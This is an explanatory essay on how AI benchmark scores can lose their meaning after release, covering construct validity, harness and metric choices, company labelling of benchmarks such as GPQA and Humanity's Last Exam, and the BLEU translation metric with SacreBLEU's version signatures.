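# Who keeps an AI benchmark's meaning intact after its authors lose control

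## What a benchmark score means and who can change it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato et al., 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that held a levelling rod steady so that surveyors could measure other heights against it. Machine learning benchmarks appeared in the late 1950s and became common in the late 1980s. Researchers first used them to find out which of two methods worked better. Companies now also quote scores when they release a model, and the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

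A benchmark usually begins with a small group of researchers who publish some tasks and a paper about them. After that, anyone can copy the tasks, correct them, rerun them with different software, or quote the results for a purpose the authors never considered. Whoever takes responsibility for a benchmark's content, rules and permitted claims after release is its steward. Many benchmarks may not have one. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 benchmarks for AI safety, counted 137 stale code repositories and 96 stale datasets. (A quiet repository doesn't prove neglect, since a finished test may need no changes. But 137 is a lot of finished tests.)

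### The parts of a benchmark

In an invented example, some researchers write 200 word problems about warehouse deliveries and call the set Delivery Sums. One problem reads: "A crate holds 12 jars. Fifteen crates arrive, and 7 of the jars are broken. How many are whole?"

The 200 problems are the tasks. Each has a reference answer, the one the authors hold to be correct (here, 173). The metric is the rule that turns a system's outputs into a number. For Delivery Sums, it is the share of problems on which the model's final number matches the reference answer at the first attempt. The harness is the software that gives the problems to the model and grades the replies. Reporting rules, often unwritten, cover what a person who publishes a score has to disclose.

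A model solves 140 of the 200 problems, and its developer reports 70%. Here is what happens to that figure when somebody changes one part and leaves the model alone:

| Part | Change | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The authors drop the 40 easiest problems, all of which the model had solved | 100 of 160, or 62.5% |
| Reference answers | A reader finds ten wrong reference answers; on eight of those problems the model had been right all along | 148 of 200, or 74% |
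| Metric | A problem now counts as solved if any of five attempts is right | 168 of 200, or 84% |
| Harness | The software cuts replies short, and 50 correct answers never appear | 90 of 200, or 45% |
| Reporting rules | The developer runs the test ten times and publishes the best run | 146 of 200, or 73% |

Someone could truthfully publish any of these as "the score on Delivery Sums." Even the original 70% means little without a comparison. If the problems offered four choices each, blind guessing would earn about 25%, and a warehouse clerk might get nearly all of them right. That is why *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) includes the random score and the human score in its list of 46 good practices for benchmark authors.

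Real models show much larger effects than the one in the harness row. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark and changed only the maximum length of a reply. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Verma then graded one fixed set of replies by three rules for finding the final answer in the text. Taking the last number in the reply gave 90.37%, and taking only a number that followed a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser search for phrases such as "the answer is" gave 54.59%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

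The most dramatic of these figures came from an eight-token limit, which nobody would use for a published result, so it illustrates broken settings more than ordinary practice. Verma's milder results are probably more relevant to published comparisons. On a sample of 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, three reasonable ways of running the test on the same model gave scores between 75.20% and 77.20%. A two-point difference is enough to reverse the order of two close competitors. A fourth way, which looked for the answer letter in the wrong place, gave 21.10%, about the score expected from guessing. The same kind of mismatch lowered one other model's score by 12.6 points and another's by only 1.6, so readers can't apply a standard correction afterwards.

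Some benchmarks test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor. For an agent, the harness (often called a scaffold) also determines which tools it has, what it remembers, and when it has to stop. In an example from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's own tool. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the gains of two to four points that papers often present as real progress between models.

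Which of those two scores is right depends on what the person quoting it wants to claim. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that on some benchmarks, changing only the scaffold can change which models look best, and it recommends testing each model in several scaffolds if the claim is about the model. If the claim is about a product that people will use with one particular scaffold, the measurement should include that scaffold.

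### Construct validity

Nobody can call a score right or wrong until it is attached to a claim, and that claim is usually broad. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that users and policymakers care about a system's mathematical ability, which nobody can observe directly, rather than its score on any particular mathematics benchmark. Psychologists call something that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence or anxiety, a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure.

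For decades, specialists in educational testing have attributed validity to the meaning people give to test scores and the actions they base on that meaning, rather than to the test itself. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued for this view in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). The field's main professional code, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, takes the same position. The American Psychological Association (APA), the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA) have published it jointly since 1966. The current edition, from 2014, calls it incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test" without specifying how the scores are interpreted and used.

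For example, a score of 70% on Delivery Sums is decent evidence that a model will solve about seven in ten short English problems of this type. It is weaker evidence that the model can do school arithmetic. It is almost no evidence that the model can check a warehouse's accounts, unless someone shows that models with higher scores also make fewer mistakes on real delivery papers.

Messick described two ways an interpretation can fail. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test is too narrow for the claim. Delivery Sums, for example, contains no smudged forms or missing figures. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than the ability being tested affects the score. It can lower scores, as when a test of subject knowledge requires so much reading that poor readers fail it, or when a harness cuts off a correct reply. It can also raise them, as in Messick's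 example of a reading test built on a passage that some pupils already knew well. AI researchers now have almost the same problem with leaked test questions.

Checking for these failures takes several kinds of evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to language models. Its checks include whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability, and whether scores rise and fall with scores on tests of similar abilities but not with scores on other tests. Older textbooks treated these as separate types of validity, while Messick treated them all as evidence towards one judgement about one interpretation.

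Some measurement theorists reject this account. One objection is that it conflates what a score means with whether a certain use of it is wise, and that a clear definition should cover only the meaning. The objection has some force for benchmarks, because the people who can answer one question often can't answer the other. The Delivery Sums team, for example, can investigate whether the benchmark measures arithmetic but can't know whether a shipping firm in Rotterdam should rely on it.

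### Who answers for a new use

The Standards divide responsibility for a test between its developer and its users. The developer should set out how it intends people to interpret and use the scores, and give evidence for that interpretation. If a likely interpretation hasn't been checked, the developer should say so and strongly caution users against it. But a user who gives the scores a new meaning must justify it with a rationale and, if necessary, new evidence. For instance, evidence that a mathematics test places pupils in the right course doesn't justify using the same results to judge their teachers. Even when the developer has supplied plenty of evidence, the user is ultimately responsible for deciding whether it fits the local situation.

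American rules on hiring tests followed the same pattern. Under the federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978, test publishers had a professional obligation to provide evidence of validity, but employers were responsible for their own compliance. J. J. Keller's *Use of other validity studies* reprints the passage. A test's name or descriptive label was not an acceptable reason to assume it was valid, according to the extracts in ERE's *Is This Test Validated for Your Industry*, yet many claims about AI rest on little more than a benchmark's name.

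Suppose a software company advertises its model as "70% accurate at logistics" based on its score on Delivery Sums. By the logic of the Standards, the company owes the public some evidence for that claim, and the benchmark's authors owe a warning only if they could have foreseen such a claim. But this division of responsibility was designed for publishers who sell tests and institutions that administer them. Anyone can download a benchmark, often without any contact with its authors, and the person who acts on the score may be a customer who has seen only the advertisement and has neither the test nor the means to check the claim.

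Guidance written for AI doesn't yet fill this gap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from ten members including the United States, Japan and the European Union, issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) in July. It advises outside evaluators who borrow a public benchmark to write down what the benchmark claims to measure and how that relates to their own purpose, and to read the test items themselves where they can. This is close to what a user is expected to do under the Standards. However, the document is for evaluators, not marketing departments, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers analysis and reporting in its own draft guide, which is voluntary. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026),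 NIST's January announcement of the draft, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge."

### Three kinds of control

Authors can lose control of a benchmark's content, how people run it, and what people say about its scores. These losses often happen together, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

A benchmark's authors can lose control of its content through copies, edits and leaks. If someone translates Delivery Sums, someone else rewords the confusing problems, and both versions circulate under the old name, two models' scores may come from different tests. If a user posts the problems and answers on a forum, a company that collects web pages as training data may pick them up and train its next model on them. The presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data is called contamination.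 The usual precaution is a held-out test set, which consists of items that the authors keep private so that nobody can train on them or tune a system to them. However, this also prevents outsiders from checking those items for mistakes.

An open test set does less harm than one might expect, at least for a long time. Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that according to statistical theory, researchers should have locked their test sets away, but they put them on the internet. The image-recognition benchmark ImageNet still identified better models for nearly a decade. When researchers later compared results across datasets, the ranking of the models largely held up, but their accuracy figures did not. Scores from an open test set were therefore more reliable for comparing models than for measuring a model's accuracy.

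That reassurance comes from a period when researchers knew what each model had trained on. They don't know this for models that train on much of the web, and Hardt warns that a worse model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them, which requires the ability to train the models further.

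Two other problems can arise without any leak. The first is Goodhart's law: a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. Developers who want a better score on Delivery Sums can drill their model on thousands of similar jar-and-crate problems, and the score may rise faster than the model's arithmetic improves. The second is saturation, when top systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. If the five best models all get between 97% and 99%, the remaining differences may reflect a few faulty reference answers.

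Control over how a test is run is easier to lose, since someone only has to write a second harness. Evaluators often have ordinary reasons to write one, as the original may be slow or may not suit a new type of model. Sometimes they have little choice, because most of the 24 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues examined gave outsiders no easy way to replicate the results. Scores can then differ between harnesses for all the reasons in Verma's experiments, even if the questions don't change.

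Authors have the hardest time using technical means to control what people say about a score. The logistics company in the example could use the original 200 problems and harness, score 70% without cheating, and still mislead its customers. Keeping the questions secret or improving the harness wouldn't prevent that.

### The powers of a steward

A steward can give each revision a version number so that readers know which test a score comes from. It can hold items back, and it can run the test itself or review other people's runs, so that results are verified rather than reported only by the developer. NIST started such a programme in July 2026, running models on data their developers cannot see, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* (2026). A steward that owns a trademark can set conditions on the use of the benchmark's name, as the organisation behind MLPerf,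 a family of speed tests for AI systems, does to police claims. A steward can also announce a deprecation, a public statement that people should no longer use the benchmark for a given purpose. Users can do the same without the authors. One user of SWE-bench, a test of software repair, first revised the benchmark and later abandoned it. Governments can legally require a test or punish false claims about its result.

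## How AI companies describe benchmarks in launch announcements

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a blog post or press release with a table of benchmark scores. The company chooses which scores to include and what to call them. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found 231 different benchmarks mentioned in the announcements for 139 model releases from 2025. The models came from 11 developers, seven of them American or European and four Chinese.

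Most of these scores don't help readers compare two companies' models. For 146 of the benchmarks (63.2%), only one developer reported a score, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in the launch of a single model. Even the most popular, AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, appeared in only 46.8% of announcements. Some of this variety is reasonable, since a model that generates video needs different tests from one that writes code. But developers created or helped create 36 of the benchmarks they used to report on their own models.

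### LiveCodeBench and its labels

Baack and colleagues also checked whether companies described the benchmarks as their authors did. They read each benchmark's paper or data repository to find what its authors claimed it measured, and sorted the claims into 22 categories such as coding, mathematics and factuality. They then compared these claims with the label each company gave the benchmark in its announcement.

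LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems that its creators update over time and describe as a test of coding ability. Only 53.7% of the announcements that quoted it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and DeepSeek and Z.ai also listed it under skills for agents. Alibaba put it under instructions, "post-training" or "text." xAI called it a coding test in one release and later used the label "Cost-efficient Intelligence."

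The other 46.3% weren't all misdescriptions. "Text" and "post-training" sound like headings from a results table, and companies may not have meant them to describe what the problems measure. "Reasoning" is at least arguable, because solving a hard programming problem requires it. "Cost-efficient Intelligence" is harder to defend, because it seems to describe the model xAI was selling rather than anything the problems test. Some of the 46.3% may also be blanks, because the researchers left the field empty when an announcement gave no label.

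One researcher assigned all the study's benchmarks to categories, and the other two reviewed the results and discussed the difficult cases. Nobody else coded them independently, so there is no figure for how often two coders would have agreed. The paper also counts SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, among the benchmarks published in 2025, an error a second coder might have caught. The study covers a single year and leaves out model cards, the longer technical documents that often accompany a release. I trust the 63.2% more than the 53.7%, because counting who used a benchmark takes much less judgement than classifying a label.

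### GPQA, from supervision experiments to a reasoning score

GPQA's whole purpose changed. Its authors wrote it for research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than the people judging them. In a typical experiment, a person who can't answer a question has to decide whether to believe an AI system's answer. The experimenter needs questions that specialists can answer but whose answers the judge can't simply look up. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study of AI safety benchmarks, quotes the GPQA authors' hope that such experiments would help people "reliably get truthful information from AI systems that surpass human capabilities."

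The design depends on specialists scoring well above everyone else. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each. Other experts in the same field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

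Companies mostly quote GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 harder questions. In 2025 it was the second most popular benchmark in Baack and colleagues' data and the most popular among Western developers. Researchers now describe it much like any other test of ability. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which packages many benchmarks for testing agents, says the benchmark evaluates "graduate-level scientific reasoning."

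The same description gives the expert score on Diamond as about 65%, but that is their score on the full set. Diamond contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so experts must have done far better than 65% on it. A reader who takes 65% as the human standard will think a model scoring 80% has beaten the experts by 15 points.

GPQA is a reasonable way to compare models, since its hard science questions have checked answers and a high score is good evidence that a model can answer more of them. Describing that score as a measure of "reasoning" is a larger claim. Baack and colleagues object that a question may be hard to search for because the information is scarce, in which case a model could answer it by remembering an obscure fact. The subject range is also narrow, with chemistry making up 47% of Diamond, physics 43% and biology 10%.

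Companies read too much into a high GPQA score when they suggest it implies that a model has outgrown human oversight and may be dangerous. The score only measures how many questions the model answered correctly. To learn whether people could supervise the model, someone would have to run the experiment GPQA was written for, with human judges and a method for helping them. Companies can quote a score without running that experiment, and GPQA's authors have no obvious way to make them run it.

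### Humanity's Last Exam

"Humanity's Last Exam" (HLE) warns readers against overinterpreting the benchmark, but the benchmark's name invites them to do so. Baack and colleagues note that the original plan was to call it "Humanity's Last Stand." The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released it in January 2025. It has 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, and 41% of the questions are mathematics.

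*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) says that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed questions with verifiable answers, but would not on its own suggest that a model could do autonomous research or had reached artificial general intelligence. The abstract nevertheless calls the exam the "final" academic benchmark of its kind. A contributor quoted by Texas A&M University (2026) later had to explain that the exam wasn't a race against AI.

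The January 2026 *Nature* version has a plainer title, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. It drops "final" from the abstract, uses the benchmark's initials for most of the text, and keeps the warning about general intelligence. These changes had little effect on what people call the benchmark, and the Harbor paper still used the full name in September 2026.

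GPT-4o's low score of 2.7% on HLE was partly a result of how the organisers chose the questions. Contributors tested their questions on leading models before submitting them, and the organisers generally accepted only questions that the models failed. More seriously, this filter could let through questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that gave the right answer counted as having failed. Human reviewers might not catch the mistake, because the organisers didn't expect them to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

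In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). It estimated that 29% of them (±3.7 points) had answers that directly conflicted with evidence in peer-reviewed literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* makes a slightly stronger claim, since a correct answer can conflict with a published paper. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of HLE, so the disputed answers would amount to roughly 5% of the whole exam. FutureHouse had no authority over HLE, but it published its findings and a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

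The maintainers had already run audits and invited the public to report errors. After FutureHouse's review they commissioned another check of the biology, chemistry and health questions. Their estimates differ from FutureHouse's partly because they used several reviewers and let the question's author reply:

| Who checked | Questions | Share in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | 29% |
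| HLE's maintainers | Sample of the whole public set | 15.4% |
| HLE's maintainers | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18% |
| HLE's maintainers, counting any single dissent | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% |

The last two rows come from the same review, so the seven-point difference between them depends only on whether one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. Phan and colleagues make a fair argument for using several experts, since in some cases only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. Even so, 15.4% is a lot for a benchmark on which companies advertise gains of a few points. The maintainers also announced HLE-Rolling, a separate version that they would keep correcting and extending.

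Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) made their own corrections in *HLE-Verified*, confirming 668 of the 2,500 questions, revising 1,143 and marking 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. The team works at Alibaba, which builds its own models, and used answers from leading models to help find errors. Experts made the final decisions, but this method could still favour corrections that models agree with. Companies that report an HLE score now have to say which version they used.

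### Whether the criticism made a difference

Baack and colleagues conclude that criticism of a benchmark "does not seem to have much impact" on its popularity with developers. Their evidence is that more than 60% of HLE's mentions in 2025 came after FutureHouse's review.

That figure is less striking given how much of 2025 remained when The Decoder reported the review on 24 July. HLE had existed only since late January, so about 47% of the time in which a company could have mentioned it that year was still to come. At a constant rate, 47% of the mentions would have come after the review. Just over 60% did, so mentions were about 1.7 times as frequent after the review as before it.

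Developers clearly didn't abandon HLE, but the review may still have had an effect. A new benchmark normally becomes more popular during its first year, and HLE might have spread faster without the bad publicity. The number of launches also varies from month to month. A better test would compare the share of announcements that mentioned HLE before and after July with the same shares for a benchmark of similar age that nobody had criticised. It would also check whether companies began to add a note about disputed answers, which a count of mentions can't show.

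The review had a more visible effect on the maintainers, who rechecked the questions and published the results. Developers could keep quoting the original score because nobody required them to switch.

### The Grok 3 chart

A company can also label a benchmark correctly and still make a misleading comparison. In February 2025 xAI launched Grok 3 with a chart of AIME 2025 scores that showed two Grok 3 models ahead of o3-mini-high, then OpenAI's best available model on this test. The chart included Grok's results under a method called cons@64 but left out o3-mini-high's (Tech Edition, 2025).

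With cons@64, a model attempts each problem 64 times and is scored on its most common answer. If a model gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts and spreads its mistakes over many different wrong answers, it will probably fail on a single attempt, but its most common answer over 64 attempts will almost certainly be right.

On single attempts, the order was reversed. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives 77.3 for Grok 3, 82 for Grok 3 mini and 86.6 for o3-mini-high. The first two figures come from xAI's announcement and the third from MathArena, a separate testing project, so even this comparison may not be equal. An OpenAI employee complained about xAI's charts on X, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that xAI was following OpenAI's own practice. If he was right, OpenAI's charts had the same problem, but readers still couldn't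 compare the results in xAI's charts.

The dispute over xAI's chart concerned one comparison and doesn't show that Grok 3 was a weak model. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini-high in its usual mode on AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench. Google's MMLU comparison for Gemini and Meta's use of Chatbot Arena to promote Llama 4 led to similar arguments. A competitor objected to xAI's chart and could embarrass the company, but couldn't make it redraw the chart. The people who write AIME set it for school pupils and have no say in how AI companies use it.

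### What benchmark authors know about the use of their work

Authors can't correct a misleading claim if they don't know that anyone is using their benchmark. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who had developed safety benchmarks on subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health. Some didn't know whether or how companies were using their benchmarks. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but still didn't know whether other developers used it.

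This affected maintenance. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark, and that person estimated an expiry date for each dataset before publishing it. The other four had made no updates since publication and planned none. The developer who had used Hugging Face had meant to keep improving the benchmark but lost the incentive when no feedback arrived. Another said the new data needed for an update was hard to obtain. Participants in industry said their own safety evaluations relied on internal methods, such as studying user logs and trying to provoke bad behaviour, and did not use published benchmarks.

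Five interviews can show that these situations occur and suggest how one leads to another, but not how common they are, so "four out of five" doesn't mean "80% of benchmark developers." Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their professional networks and social media, and people may describe their own work generously. The results also may not apply to general ability tests. GPQA's developers can find their benchmark repeatedly in launch announcements, whereas Baack and colleagues found no benchmark for bias, harm or other safety problems among the 231 in their data. Companies usually put safety results in model cards, which Baack and colleagues left out, so developers of safety benchmarks would have to look there for theirs.

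## The BLEU translation metric and its version labels

Since 2002, translation researchers have relied on a metric called BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), which rates a machine's translation by how much of its wording also appears in a human one. Scores were hard to compare because different programs calculated BLEU slightly differently, and researchers often didn't record which method they had used. In 2018 one researcher released a free tool that standardized the settings and printed a version label with every score. Many translation researchers now use it.

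Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM proposed the metric in *Bleu: a method for automatic evaluation of machine translation* (2002). Human evaluations could take months, while developers changed their systems daily and wanted to know which changes had helped. The IBM team offered BLEU as an "understudy" to skilled human judges when someone needed quick or frequent evaluations. The word implied that human judges would keep the main role.

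### Calculating a score

BLEU needs at least one reference, which is a human translation of the same text. The software splits the machine translation and the reference into tokens, mostly words and punctuation marks. It then calculates what share of the machine translation's n-grams, or runs of n tokens, also occur in the reference. It does this for single tokens (p₁), pairs (p₂), threes (p₃) and fours (p₄). Repeating a common word doesn't help, because BLEU counts an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference.

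A system could still do well by translating only the easy parts, so the formula includes a brevity penalty (BP). BP is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. If the output is shorter, BP is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output. The standard form is:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. They also add up the n-gram counts over a whole test set before calculating anything, but one sentence is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the reference is "She bought the well-known painting in Paris." and the machine produces "She purchased the well-known painting in Paris." One program keeps "well-known" whole, and another splits it into "well", "-" and "known":

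| | "well-known" kept whole | "well-known" split |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in each text | 8 | 10 |
| Single tokens that match | 7 of 8 | 9 of 10 |
| Pairs | 5 of 7 | 7 of 9 |
| Threes | 4 of 6 | 6 of 8 |
| Fours | 3 of 5 | 5 of 7 |
| Product of the four shares | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| BLEU | 70.7 | 78.3 |

The brevity penalty is 1 in both columns because the two texts are equally long. Splitting the word adds matching tokens around the one word that differs, so the same translation scores 7.6 points higher.

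### How far real scores moved

The effect is smaller on a full test set, but it can still exceed the improvement that a paper reports. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one system's output in 12 language directions from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs annual translation contests. Splitting hyphenated words added at most half a point. Across three common ways of preparing the text, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged about one point. The gap reached 1.8 points for German into English, where the same translations scored from 31.2 to 33.0. Ignoring capital letters as well raised the score to 34.2. The number of references had a larger effect. One system's score for English into Finnish rose from 22.04 to 25.25 with a second reference.

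Readers could have allowed for these differences if papers had listed their settings. Post checked seven influential papers and couldn't determine the settings for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Sometimes it was also unclear which test a paper had used. WMT's 2014 English–German test has two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004, because the organisers removed some faulty material and later restored it in corrected form. Many researchers didn't know this. An early version of Post's own research software also mistakenly altered the reference translations, which shifted scores by half a point.

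### SacreBLEU and its signatures

Post worked at Amazon and had no power over how other researchers reported BLEU, but could make the consistent method the easiest to use. There was a precedent in research on parsers, programs that analyse the grammar of a sentence. Researchers in that field had compared scores across papers for decades because they shared one scoring program and one settings file.

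Post's tool, SacreBLEU, works in four steps:

1. The researcher names a test set and a language pair, and the tool downloads the original sentences and the reference translations.
2. The researcher translates the sentences with the system under test and supplies the output as ordinary text, without splitting it into tokens.
3. The tool splits the output and the reference by the same built-in rules. The researcher never has to touch the reference, which was where most of the differences had come from.
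4. The tool prints the score and a signature, a short string that records the settings.

The signature is a single line of text, in which plus signs join the name of the metric to a series of fields. An example in Post's paper has seven fields:

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `c.mixed` | Capital letters matter |
| `l.en-de` | English into German |
| `#.1` | One reference translation |
| `s.exp` | Exponential smoothing, a rule for cases where no n-gram of some length matches |
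| `t.wmt14` | WMT's 2014 test set, in the shorter version |
| `tok.13a` | WMT's standard rules for splitting text |
| `v.1.2.10` | The version of SacreBLEU |

Two scores with this signature come from the same test and the same calculation. Later signatures guarantee less. SacreBLEU's documentation shows version 2.0.0 printing a string with no language pair or test set, so papers have to name those separately. Using the same setting every time also doesn't make it the right one. In the documentation's example, a Japanese translation scores 2.1 with the default rules, `13a`, and 14.5 with rules for Japanese. A reader can spot the mistake from the signature only by knowing what `13a` does to Japanese.

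### What researchers did with the tool

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers that compared translation systems at major computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them, and 74.3% used it alone, with no second metric and no human judges. That share reached 82.1% in 2019–2020.

Nearly 40% of the papers from 2019–2020 compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers, a practice that was rare before 2015. Using the same calculation matters most when scores are copied. To show the danger, Marie and colleagues scored one system's Japanese–English output after several common kinds of text processing and got BLEU scores from 25.5 to 27.8.

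SacreBLEU became more popular each year after its release, but in 2020 it was still "far from widely adopted." The survey counted a paper as a user if it applied the tool to even one system, so fewer papers used it correctly than were counted. Some authors left out the signature, and others compared a SacreBLEU score with one from a different program, which defeats the tool's purpose. In 38 papers from 2019–2020 (17.4%), the authors relied only on BLEU, copied scores, didn't use SacreBLEU, ran no test of statistical significance and compared systems that had used different data.

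The survey covered only the tool's first two or three years, too early to judge its eventual success. WMT's organisers have since used SacreBLEU for their own baseline scores and printed the signatures in footnotes. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) compares translations from 2023, 2025 and 2026 and rescores all three sets with one version of SacreBLEU, which was possible because the old translations were available. A researcher who copies a score from somebody else's paper usually has only the number, and can't recalculate it or test whether a difference from it is due to chance. Marie and colleagues call SacreBLEU a patch for this reason and recommend that researchers avoid copied scores altogether.

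### Comparable scores can still mislead

A signature makes scores comparable but does not make them valid. If the machine in the earlier example had produced "She sold the well-known painting in Paris," it would have scored 70.7, the same as with "purchased," because neither word is in the reference. The fragment "the well-known painting in Paris." would have scored 71.7, even after the brevity penalty. All three scores would carry the same signature.

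Such errors might average out over thousands of sentences. WMT has investigated this since 2008 through its annual metrics task, a contest in which the organisers compare automatic scores with human ratings of the same translations. For the 2022 contest, professional translators and trained raters marked each error they found in a sample of translations. A translation usually lost five points for a major error and one for a minor error, and it lost 0.1 for a slip in punctuation.

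*Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022), whose subtitle advises readers to "Stop Using BLEU", ranked BLEU 19th out of 20 metrics and last among the 13 that used a reference translation. The best metrics were neural ones such as COMET, a language model trained on past human ratings to predict new ones. In a wider check on 564 pairs of translation systems, BLEU's ranking matched that of bilingual raters in 71% of pairs, compared with 86% for the best neural metric and 50% expected by chance.

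The result depends heavily on who the human raters are. On other language pairs, WMT had used crowd workers who compared each translation with the reference and didn't need to understand the original. Against their ratings, BLEU did slightly better than that neural metric, at 65% to 62%. Freitag and colleagues suspect that the workers were matching words without thinking much about meaning, and WMT had already discarded 63% of the ratings because they failed quality checks. Bilingual raters are better judges of translation. However, some organisers came from Unbabel and the National Research Council Canada, which had developed metrics in the contest. They entered older, frozen versions of those metrics.

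The 2025 contest weakened the case against BLEU. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covers a test on longer, harder texts in 16 language pairs, 14 of which had reference translations. On those 14, BLEU agreed with human raters on which of two systems was better about 77% of the time, compared with 70% for COMET-22, one of the top metrics of 2022. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model that the organisers asked to rate translations, reached 85%.

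One reason is that developers had started to train translation systems to score well on metrics like COMET. When the organisers excluded the systems most likely to have been trained this way, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 on a related measure of agreement, while BLEU barely changed, at 0.769. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and BLEU was probably unaffected because few developers now optimise for it. Such training can't be the whole explanation, since even without those systems COMET-22 only matched BLEU, which it had easily outperformed in 2022. Lavie and colleagues say the result needs more analysis.

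They also estimated that a BLEU difference had to reach 3.0 points to give 80% confidence that human ratings would show a statistically significant difference. Researchers have commonly treated a difference of 0.5 points as meaningful. Post's tool usefully removes discrepancies of about a point, but a correctly labelled gain of one point is still weak evidence that a system translates better.

### What translation papers report now

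WMT can rank metrics and publish advice but can't make authors follow it. Journal editors and conference reviewers have more direct power, and some have used it to protect BLEU. Marie and colleagues quote a 2017 conference reviewer who was suspicious of a paper because it reported a rival metric but not BLEU.

*Order in the Evaluation Court* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from thousands of papers published between 2020 and 2025. BLEU appeared in 87.4% of the translation papers. COMET had also become a major metric, but only 182 of the 847 translation papers included a human evaluation. The 87.4% is less certain than the 98.8% that Marie and colleagues found by hand. On a sample of 110 papers, the language models and human readers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper used automatic metrics at all. Part of the drop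 may therefore come from the difference in method.

The clearer change is that papers now often report BLEU alongside other metrics. *ACADATA* (2025), which introduces a collection of academic texts for translation, reports it with two versions of COMET and a metric for how coherent a passage is. This helps when the metrics have different weaknesses. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) found that people preferred GPT-4o's translations into Hausa, a West African language, while BLEU ranked Claude first. In Fongbe, spoken mainly in Benin, COMET gave the competing systems nearly identical scores, so it could not replace BLEU. The study compared only three systems per language, so it is weak evidence of how often the metrics go wrong. All of the metrics have difficulty with literary translation. In *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded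 Machine Translation* (2026), a study based on the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, BLEU's ranking of eight models had almost no correlation with the human ranking, and newer metrics did only somewhat better.

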